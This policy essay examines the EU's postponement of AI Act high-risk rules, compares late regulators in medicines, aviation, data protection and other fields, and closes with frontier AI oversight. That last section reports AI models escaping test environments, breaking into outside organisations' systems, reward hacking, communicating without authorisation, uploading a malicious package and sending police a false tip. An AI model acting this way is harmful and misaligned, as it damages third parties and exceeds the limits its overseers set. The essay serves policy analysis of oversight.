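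The delay will permanently reduce what the authorities can oversee. A system already on sale before the high-risk rules start is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The original AI Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus gives vendors 16 more months to qualify for it. If a vendor sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Software changes often, so many vendors will probably lose the exemption. But somebody has to judge whether an update is significant, and vendors have an incentive to call their own updates minor.

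The Omnibus weakened oversight in some ways but also added to it. Legislators banned AI systems made to create sexual images of people without their consent. They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems that are built on a general-purpose model from the same company or that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. In these cases, the office can inspect companies' premises and impose fines.

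The AI Office can do this work with fewer people. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states, estimated that national authorities would together need 117 full-time posts for it and the AI Office 53, of which existing staff could fill 15. The 117 posts amount to little more than four per country, too few for a specialist team in each, so centralising the work is a sensible answer to the shortage of experts. But it reduces independence. The Commission told the states that the AI Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, and so would not have to meet the same independence requirements.

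### The savings and the missing assessment

The Commission expected its proposal to save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The proposal itself, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Commission, 2025), gives a range of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The whole width of that range comes from uncertainty about the savings from the new dates for high-risk rules, estimated at between €68 million and €204 million.

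More than half of the headline figure is unrelated to the delay. The Commission expected companies to save €222.75 million by no longer having to ensure that their staff understood AI. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker form of that duty, so companies will probably save less. The figures also cover only administrative costs and don't account for harm that the high-risk rules might have prevented between August 2026 and December 2027.

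An impact assessment, the Commission's usual study of a proposal's effects and alternatives, could have looked at both sides. The Commission did not carry one out because, it said, the amendments were technical and there were no policy options worth comparing. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment when a proposal is likely to have major effects or there are alternatives to choose from.

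Parliament and the Council had alternatives, since they chose fixed dates over the Commission's flexible ones. They could also have started the simpler duties on time, or kept the original date and suspended only the fines.

### Who wanted the delay

Industry groups welcomed the delay but disagreed about its form. Connect Europe and the GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted the high-risk rules to start a year after the standards were ready. The rules would then have had no certain start date, and the experts whom companies send to standards committees would have had little reason to hurry. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, preferred fixed dates and named the two that legislators later chose, but this is weak evidence of its influence because the proposal already contained both dates. Small companies that answered the Commission's consultation asked for guidance, support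 tools and simpler compliance more than for changes to the law.

The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay itself and said the changes went far beyond the "targeted modification" they were supposed to be. Other civil society groups focused on the EU's public database of AI systems. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register a system used in a sensitive field if they had judged it not to be high-risk. Without registration, outsiders would find it hard to know which companies had exempted themselves.

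In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing the AI Act's practical problems, but opposed ending registration and weakening the duty to train staff. They also wanted strict limits on a new permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

Legislators gave the critics part of what they wanted. Companies must still register the systems they have exempted, though with less information, and may use sensitive data to check for bias only where "strictly necessary". But legislators kept the delay, which was probably the hardest part to oppose because a consumer group that wanted the rules to start on time had to explain who would enforce them.

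### Would the duties have protected anyone?

Supporters of the delay have a point when they say that duties without standards burden companies and protect nobody. Without the delay, a small vendor of hiring software would have had to guess in August 2026 what a regulator would accept as fair. It might have paid a consultant to write hundreds of pages of documentation that no authority was ready to read. Uncertainty about the GDPR's broad principles seems to have cost European start-ups some investment, even though regulators had years to prepare for that law.

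But the European Commission reminded member states in December 2025 that standards are voluntary and that companies can meet the high-risk requirements without them. Some of the postponed duties hardly need a standard. Employers, for example, would have had to tell job applicants that they were using high-risk software to help make decisions about them.

The delay also keeps job applicants from using a right that doesn't depend on an inspector. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. The article was not postponed, but the European Commission acknowledged that it would have no practical effect for now, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Without the delay, a woman whom a hiring tool ranked too low could have taken the employer's explanation to a court or an equality body, even in a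 country with no AI authority.

The argument therefore supports delaying duties that depend on technical tests, such as accuracy, but it is a poor reason to delay duties to keep records or inform people, which legislators postponed at the same time.

### Was capacity the real reason?

The delay also had political causes. The Commission set out its plan to cut regulatory burdens in February 2025, six months before member states missed their deadline, and its work programme for that year already promised a package on digital rules. According to Uuk's summary of its reporting, the New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation and shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

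The Commission might have sought some delay even if all 27 authorities had been ready, but the delay would have been harder to justify. The preamble to the Omnibus says that late standards and late authorities put the start of the rules at risk. If both had been ready on time, the legislators would have had to argue openly that the duties were too expensive.

### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea put its rules into force and postponed only the penalties. When the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, which are small in any case, at up to 30 million won (about $20,000). Companies must comply in the meantime, and officials can learn from the questions and complaints they receive. Grace periods can be extended too, but a ministry whose rules are already in force can't say that its new staff would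 have nothing to do.

Colorado postponed the duties themselves, although its attorney general was already in place to enforce them. In August 2025, legislators moved the start date of the state's 2024 AI law from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Before then, both chambers passed the narrower replacement that followed xAI's lawsuit. Capacity was not the main problem. The state used the extra time to reduce the duties it would have to enforce, which could also happen in the EU before December 2027.

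### Did anyone use the extra time?

Several EU states kept building their oversight systems after the Commission proposed the delay, which suggests that a postponement does not stop all work. Finland's law took effect in January 2026, the Dutch government published a draft in April, and Poland's lower house passed a bill in June.

Germany is the most important case. ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported in June that the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, would become the country's main AI authority. On 29 July the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was taking up the role immediately. This was almost a year after the deadline but four days before 2 August, when several other parts of the AI Act took effect on schedule. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported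 that national authorities would share responsibility from that day for enforcing the bans on certain practices and the new rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. The approaching date may have helped prompt the German government to act.

Other countries were not ready for that day. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article, reported on 6 August that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. However, the Future of Life Institute lists three Danish authorities that a law named in 2025. That law may not have covered the duties that had just started. If so, Denmark was late for the next stage despite being one of the first EU countries to act.

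*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies with AI Act duties in 30 countries as of 1 September, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Bulgaria is the only EU member whose arrangements it describes as undefined. Comparing this with the June count, when six states had named nobody, may overstate progress because the two counts use different methods. Cabas Arráiz includes regulators in Austria and Belgium that the Future of Life Institute described in June as expected but not yet appointed, so some of his entries may have been plans.

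None of these sources gives figures for inspectors or budgets. When Germany's law passed its final parliamentary stage, TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a statement from an association of testing companies, welcomed it and called for capable market surveillance to be built up quickly. The association's members could gain business from stricter testing, but the point is fair, because Germany had chosen its authority but still had to equip it.

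National budgets for 2027 will be an early sign of whether the delay is helping, because a government that uses the time well will pay for specialists that year, before the high-risk rules start. Authorities must also report to the Commission every year, and their first reports should show whether they have investigated any banned practices or misleading chatbots. An authority that has not enforced the rules already in force is unlikely to be ready to oversee hiring software.

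Signs that the delay is causing further delay would include governments putting off recruitment until late 2027, standards running late again, or a proposal for a third set of dates. The Commission's guidelines on how the high-risk rules fit with product safety law are due by 1 August 2027, only four months before the first of those rules start. If the guidelines are late, companies will have the same complaint as in 2025.

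The Commission can restore some pressure without changing any date by opening infringement proceedings against any state that has still not named its authorities. These proceedings may end in the EU's Court of Justice.

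## What happened in other industries that were overseen late?

Governments that postpone oversight sometimes build it later, but not reliably, which makes postponing it riskier. The United States took about three decades to get real control over new medicines and air traffic, and both systems later became models for other countries. Britain began licensing fertility clinics while there were still few of them, and the US Congress created a consumer finance regulator that was running within about two years.

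In each case, the gap is the time between a product coming into common use and a public body having both the power to make companies change it and enough staff to use that power. Neither date is exact, so the gaps are approximate.

### American medicines

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* helped the Pure Food and Drugs Act pass in 1906, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of American drug law. The law allowed the agency that became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against impure or mislabelled products. But companies did not have to test new drugs, and could legally sell a poisonous one if the label was accurate.

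By the 1930s the law was widely seen as obsolete. FDA officials exhibited harmful products that were all legal, in a display a reporter called the American Chamber of Horrors. Even so, a bill to replace the law stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the period.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the mass poisoning that ended the deadlock. In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients had safely taken as a tablet for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

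The FDA put nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search for the remaining bottles. They checked 20,000 sales slips at one business alone, and a salesman in Texas told them where his deliveries had gone only after state authorities jailed him. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The name "Elixir Sulfanilamide" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not, so the FDA could seize it for misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to get it back.

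The agriculture secretary's report presented the deaths as avoidable and called for a new law, according to *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal cases. On 25 June 1938, President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes this as the point when the FDA began to change from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones.

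The FDA's new job needed more experts than its old one, and they came slowly. In 1954 the agency still had fewer than 1,000 employees to regulate more than a quarter of the country's trade in consumer goods, according to *George P. Larrick*, the FDA's profile of its commissioner at the time. Frances Kelsey, who joined in August 1960, recalled in an account published by the FDA that 12 or 13 medical officers reviewed new drugs, some of them half-time. Reviewers earned far less than doctors could elsewhere, and some left to work for drug companies.

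One of Kelsey's first assignments was thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe. Her supervisors gave it to her, their newest recruit, because they expected it to be easy. If the FDA did not object to an application within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, repeatedly found the application incomplete. She recalled that many of the clinical reports were more testimonials than scientific studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked the drug to painful nerve damage, and she began to ask what it might do during pregnancy.

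The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, while the American application was still pending. The FDA cites an estimate that more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities because their mothers had taken the drug. Kelsey had held it back despite constant pressure from the American applicant, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Her refusal shows what one capable official with legal power can do, but the safeguard depended on the FDA meeting a deadline. If it had failed to object within 60 days, the drug would have gone on sale, and Kelsey understood that this had once happened with another application. She also learned only after the drug's withdrawal how widely the applicant had distributed it to American doctors in its trials.

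News reports about Kelsey in July 1962 revived a drug bill that was already before Congress, and the thalidomide disaster helped it pass. The resulting law required companies to prove that a new drug works, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. This requirement had little to do with the disaster, since thalidomide did help people sleep. New rules on trials addressed the problem more directly by making companies submit their studies from the start.

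### Who paid for the reviewers

The FDA gained its powers because of disasters, but much of its staff growth had other causes. Its budget grew from $5 million in 1954 to more than $50 million in 1965, and its staff grew to almost 4,000. The FDA traces the start of this growth to a citizens' advisory committee that first met in February 1955, more than seven years before the thalidomide law.

The next large increase came in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees. The government had considered such fees since the 1950s, and the FDA had objected to them for at least three decades, according to Woodcock and Junod. By 1992, American patients, including people with AIDS, were waiting for drugs already available in other countries. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* attributes the delays to chronic understaffing and reports that the number of full-time posts in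 drug review nearly doubled, from 1,277 in 1992 to 2,503 in 2004.

GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, and that cuts to the FDA's other work funded part of the improvement. Between 1992 and 2000 drug review gained 1,069 posts, while the rest of the agency, including food safety and medical devices, lost 1,165. The law required the FDA to keep up its own spending on drug review, to stop Congress from replacing public money with drug companies' fees. Congress also did not fund pay rises for several years, so managers took the money from programmes without fees. As a result, the FDA inspected fewer makers of medical devices.

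According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration*, the agency's staff grew by 19% between 1980 and 2006, but the number of staff paid for by Congress's ordinary funding grew by less than 1%.

GAO's figures only weakly support critics' claim that the fees led reviewers to approve unsafe drugs. Safety withdrawals rose from 3.10% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference of about one drug in 270. The rate for drugs approved between 1997 and 2000 looks more worrying, at 5.34%, but the FDA objected that with so few withdrawals, a four-year figure could easily be distorted.

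### American aviation

The aviation industry asked for oversight almost from the start. Its leaders believed that aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential until the federal government improved safety, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History*. At their urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, just as airlines were starting scheduled passenger flights. The act gave the commerce secretary a dual mandate to foster air commerce and to regulate it by licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

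The department hired its first inspector in December 1926 at $5,000 a year, according to the FAA. FAA employment figures show that its aviation staff grew from 234 in 1927 to 2,411 in 1931, but some of them ran navigation aids rather than inspecting. The department paid little attention to enforcement at first, according to another FAA history.

Plane crashes that killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, in 1931 and Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935 increased the pressure for reform. In 1938 Congress moved aviation oversight from the Commerce Department to an independent authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. Two years later, Roosevelt split the authority and returned safety enforcement to the Commerce Department.

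After the Second World War, air traffic more than doubled, but the number of aviation staff fell from 18,452 in 1949 to 15,067 in 1954. In 1953 a senior Commerce Department official reported that the government was doing an effective job on air safety. But according to Time's *The Shrinking Air*, pilots estimated that commercial flights had four near misses a day, and the airlines and the Air Force considered the traffic control system hopelessly obsolete.

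On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958. President Eisenhower called for an independent agency that June, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and signed the law creating it in August.

Kennedy, writing for History.com, credits the 1958 law to public outcry, press coverage and the investigation of the Grand Canyon crash. But work on reform had already begun. In February 1956, four months before the crash, Eisenhower appointed a retired general, Ted Curtis, to study future air traffic, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*.

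The aviation agency had 17,110 employees on the day of the collision and 25,805 two years later, before the new agency existed. By the middle of 1961, the new agency had 42,958. Some of these people had transferred from other bodies and many controlled air traffic, so the number of people who checked airlines grew by much less.

The larger agency also reacted faster. In December 1960 two airliners collided over Brooklyn, killing everyone on board and several people on the ground. The FAA quickly required pilots to report faulty radios and navigation equipment and limited speeds near airports. After the Grand Canyon collision, a comparable reform had taken two years and an act of Congress.

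### Data protection in the EU

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, every member state already had a data protection authority, and some had existed since the 1970s. The new law greatly increased their powers, allowing fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Governments had two years' notice and used some of that time to expand the authorities, whose combined staff grew by 42% and combined budgets by 49% from 2016 to 2019.

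Much of the work of enforcing the GDPR fell to one small country, Ireland, because the authority where a company has its European headquarters leads most cross-border cases, and Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have theirs there. The Irish government raised its data protection authority's budget from €1.9 million in 2014 to €11.7 million in 2018, but the authority didn't fine a large platform until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, in a dispute that began when an Austrian student, Max Schrems, complained in 2013.

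The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance helped its supporters, but no single disaster produced the law. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, broke two months before the law took effect, too late to influence it.

This is the closest precedent for the AI Act, because the same governments had to equip national authorities by a deadline set in an EU law. They increased budgets, and the deadline did not move. But they were expanding existing offices, which still needed two to five years to finish their first big cases.

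### Regulators built early or quickly

Britain started overseeing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) when it was still rare. The world's first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in 1978. In 1984, a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a licensing body and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos for research. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the licensing authority it created began work in 1991.

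In 1985, five years before the act, doctors and scientists set up a voluntary body to license clinics and research. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because many MPs wanted to ban embryo research, and a bill to do so had won a Commons vote that year. The 1990 act made it a crime to create an embryo outside the body without a licence. Every clinic therefore had to apply to the authority, and the clinics' fees paid for much of its work.

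Ofcom hired people for a law that Parliament had not yet passed. The government said in 2020 that it would give Ofcom responsibility for online safety. To pay for the preparation, the government let Ofcom keep some of the radio licence fees it collected. When the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, about 350 people at Ofcom were working on online safety, including some from large technology companies. The first duties on companies to deal with illegal content took effect in March 2025.

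Ofcom was early relative to the law, but by 2025 British children had been using social media for nearly two decades. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, did much to build support for the act. She killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online, and in 2022 a coroner concluded that this material had contributed to her death.

Millions of US families lost their homes in the financial crisis of 2008 after reckless mortgage lending by banks. Responsibility for protecting borrowers had been split among seven federal agencies. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and had almost 1,000 staff by the autumn of 2012. It could grow so quickly because many of its first examiners transferred from the older agencies. Its money came from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so Congress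 did not have to approve its budget each year.

That protected the bureau from Congress but not from the president. In February 2025 its acting director, who was also the White House budget director, ordered staff to stop nearly all their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next payment. In April the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, and a court intervened. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

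### The gaps compared

| Case | Gap | Trigger for change | Harm in the meantime | Growth in staff and powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | 32 years from the first law (1906) to safety checks before sale (1938), and 54 more to the fees that paid for reviewers (1992) | Deaths in 1937; thalidomide; slow approvals | More than 100 deaths from one product in 1937 | Staff from under 1,000 (1954) to almost 4,000 (1965); posts in drug review nearly doubled, 1992–2004 |
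| US aviation | About 32 years, from scheduled flights in the mid-1920s to an independent agency in 1958 | Crashes in 1931 and 1935; midair collisions in 1956 and 1958 | 128 deaths over the Grand Canyon alone | Staff from 17,110 (1956) to 42,958 (1961) |
| EU data protection | About 15 years, from mass use of social media to large fines on platforms in 2021 | A law with a fixed start date | Misuse of personal data, such as Cambridge Analytica | Staff up 42%, 2016–2019; fines of up to 4% of turnover |
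| UK embryology | 13 years from the first IVF birth to licensing in 1991 (7 to voluntary licensing) | Ethical objections and the threat of a ban | No comparable disaster | A licence required by criminal law; fees from clinics |
| UK online safety | Nearly 20 years, from mass use of social media to the first duties in 2025 | Children's deaths and public campaigns | Self-harm and suicides linked to online material | About 350 staff by 2023, before any duties applied |
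| US consumer finance | About 10 years, from the boom in risky mortgages to the bureau's opening in 2011 | The financial crisis of 2008 | Millions of lost homes | Almost 1,000 staff by 2012; severe cuts attempted in 2025 |

Only embryology had a regulator before the product was common. Ofcom and the consumer bureau hired quickly, but only after the public had been using the products for years. In the two oldest cases, medicines and aviation, most of the delay in oversight came after the first law. Congress passed those laws in 1906 and 1926, and each regulator then spent decades with too little power or too few people.

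### When late building worked

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* observes that scholars now widely accept that new regulation follows tragedies and scandals, and that they treat this as an alternative to capture theory. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, point to a large literature on the subject. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, describes the enactment of major American financial rules as "invariably crisis driven".

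Some of these scholars see it as a weakness. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) summarises their view that voters' anger after a crisis pushes legislators into hasty and badly designed laws. The cases here fit that criticism poorly, because in each one the disaster forced a decision on a plan that already existed. The drug bill of 1938 had been in Congress for five years, and the 1962 bill was also pending. Eisenhower's study of air traffic began before the Grand Canyon collision, and Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer finance regulator in 2007.

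This means much depends on officials and legislators who prepare before others are paying attention. Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, describes how the agency's staff exploited opportunities to expand their influence, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in the free-market publication Reason. The review presents this as bureaucrats gaining power, but it is also how a country gets a workable law eight months after a poisoning. A government will have more trouble using a crisis well if it has neither a draft law nor anyone who knows what one should contain.

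People also need to be able to trace the harm to its cause. When the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, called for a new law after the 1937 deaths, he also listed other dangerous products from the same period. They included dinitrophenol, which had been killing and blinding people for some years; cinchophen, which damaged patients' livers; and thyroid and radium preparations, which had poisoned others. The drug bill was already in Congress during at least some of this, but these deaths and injuries did not get it passed.

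The victims of Elixir Sulfanilamide were easier to identify than the dinitrophenol patients because they fell ill quickly with similar symptoms, and all had taken a product from one company. A chemist could find the poison in it. Job applicants whom software ranks unfairly are harder to identify than either group.

Regulators also need stable funding that is protected from more than one threat. Fees rescued drug review but left other programmes short of money. Funding from the Federal Reserve shielded the consumer bureau from Congress's yearly budget decisions for 14 years, until an administration declined to collect it. The embryology authority's arrangement worked better, partly because its fees came from clinics that needed its licences and wanted the public to trust them.

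A licensing requirement also gives companies a reason to want a well-staffed regulator, because understaffing slows approvals. Complaints about slow approvals helped the FDA get funding for more than a thousand extra posts, though not until 1992. A company under investigation by a data protection authority has little reason to ask for more inspectors, and the same will be true of most companies under the AI Act.

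The last condition is an existing profession to recruit from. The consumer bureau hired bank examiners, the embryology authority could consult doctors and scientists who were already licensing one another, and the FAA's founders took over a working air traffic service. Where a regulator had to compete with industry for the same few specialists, as the FDA did for doctors in 1960, changing the law did not solve the problem. AI regulators also have to compete with industry for people who test frontier models, a profession only a few years old.

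### The disasters that produced no regulator

All six cases ended with a regulator in place, so they cannot show how often late oversight fails. A fair test would start from a list of disasters or dangerous products and count how many led to effective oversight. It would include industries that died out before they were regulated. Passenger airships, for example, disappeared after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, before anyone had to build a mature system for overseeing them.

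Kelsey's recollections include a smaller example. Shortly before she moved to South Dakota in 1952, two volunteers died at the university there in a study of morphine-like drugs. She thought the deaths showed the need for controls on experimental drugs, but the case remained a local tragedy, and the controls came only after thalidomide, ten years later.

Governments can also respond to a disaster without building any capacity for oversight. *Policy Shock*, a book about the aftermath of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, finds that responses range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to reorganising government and tightening rules. Governments have split up nuclear and offshore oil regulators after accidents, and these cases show the same range.

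Governments sometimes cut an oversight agency's staff even after a disaster. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within weeks the Trump administration began firing several hundred employees of the Federal Aviation Administration, Fortune (2025) reported. The transportation secretary put the number at fewer than 400, a small part of the agency, and the cuts mainly affected recent recruits. But according to one air traffic controller, those fired included people hired to maintain radar and landing equipment.

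Rebuilding lost capacity is slow even when the agency and its powers survive. In 1981 President Reagan fired about 11,400 striking air traffic controllers. The FAA's total staff fell from 55,361 in 1980 to 42,590 in 1981, and in 1987 it was still more than 7,000 below its 1980 level, despite an accelerated hiring programme.

Irreversible harms are also under-represented. In aviation, lessons from each crash made later flights safer, and the industry could withstand the losses. Thalidomide's victims lived with its effects for the rest of their lives, and the new law could protect only other people's children. Statistics make late oversight look successful because they measure what happened to later users.

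Slow harms are the most likely to be missing from a list like this, because they seldom produce events that get laws passed. Asbestos is a well-documented exception. British inspectors reported in 1930 that its dust was damaging the lungs of factory workers, and Britain introduced rules for the factories a year later. But people who breathe the dust often fall ill only decades later, when they may have changed jobs several times. Builders went on using asbestos widely after the Second World War, and Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. By then, it was in buildings all over the country, and people are still dying from it.

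## What does late oversight mean for the most advanced AI?

Flying became safer partly because crashes are hard to hide and investigators can study the wreckage. But when a frontier model misbehaves during a test, its developer may be the only one who knows. In 2026 several models under test broke into the computers of outside organisations, and governments heard about most of these cases from the companies responsible.

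### What an overseer needs

To oversee a frontier model, a public body has to know that a developer is building it in time to act before its release. It needs access to the model to run its own tests. It has to judge the developer's safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for its planned use. It must hear quickly when something goes wrong, including inside the developer's laboratory. It also needs the power to stop the developer from releasing or running the model.

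The table shows what the EU, Britain and the United States had in early December 2026.

| Task | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing of a model before release | Developers must notify the Commission | No duty; AISI relies on what developers tell it | No federal duty; developers may ask whether a model is covered |
| Access to test it | The Commission can demand it | Voluntary | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
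| Judging the safety case | Developers must assess and reduce risks, and the AI Office can question them | AISI can give its opinion | The National Security Agency (NSA) rates hacking ability against a secret threshold |
| Hearing of incidents | Duty to report "serious incidents" | No duty | No federal duty |
| Power to stop | Can restrict a model or take it off the market | None specific to AI; a cyber security amendment is pending | No AI statute; the government used export controls in June |

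### The models that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI's detailed account, published on 26 August, described several kinds of bad behaviour, including unauthorised communication, excessive persistence and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

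Huxiu also cites safety experts who found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. If the experts are right, the company had a warning about two months before the public knew. An overseer with its own staff at OpenAI, or with a right to hear about such signs, could have asked the company to stop training.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models between 30 July and 9 September. The test instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment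 in these cases. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026).

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Police in Philadelphia also learned late that, in July, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to their website on unsolved murders. The company took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026).

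British government testers reported one incident, involving an Anthropic model, that the company's count of four leaves out. One case proves little, but it suggests that outside testers can find incidents that developers miss, even without legal powers. Nobody knows how many break-ins remain unknown, because almost every incident on the list is one that a company noticed and chose to publish.

### The AI Office's first cases

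The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect them. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk and restrict access to a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

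The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers of the most advanced models got extra questions about how they assess and reduce systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale harms that such models could cause. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office had also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on the models, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post it had failed to fill for much of 2025.

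By mid-October the office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had first looked at documents the companies supplied voluntarily and judged them insufficient. This is the clearest evidence so far for the value of legal powers, because AISI, which lacks them, could only have accepted the documents or asked again.

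But the AI Act may not cover what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before going on the market. Most of the duties fall on companies that have placed a model on the market, and OpenAI's models were still in testing. Huxiu argues that the legislators had a finished product in mind and so left a gap where the worst behaviour of 2026 occurred. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about the law's reach.

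The duty to report incidents has the same problem. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar future incidents may escape the duty. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writing for a company that sells compliance training, doubts that OpenAI had to file even the report it did. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, named after the software library RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

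The notification duty starts earlier. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before anybody can use it, but may have to argue about whether it can examine the model at that stage. According to Huxiu, some American states are applying their rules earlier. Illinois's AI safety law, for example, covers development.

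### Ten gaps in Britain

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI. Five of them concern the tasks in the table. Britain has no statutory right of access to models, no independent check on developers' safety claims and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. It also has no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt a model's deployment.

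The other five gaps would matter even if AISI had all those powers. Nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable, so a regulator would not know what to enforce. Controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models are too weak, a weakness the break-ins exposed. Safeguards are also insufficient for irreversible releases, for people seeking compensation and for whistleblowers.

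The committee praises AISI's work but notes that nobody has to act if AISI disagrees with a company about safety. The MPs want a regulator separate from AISI. This would protect AISI's scientists' conversations with developers, who might say less to a body that could fine them. But the regulator would be another body competing for the same few experts.

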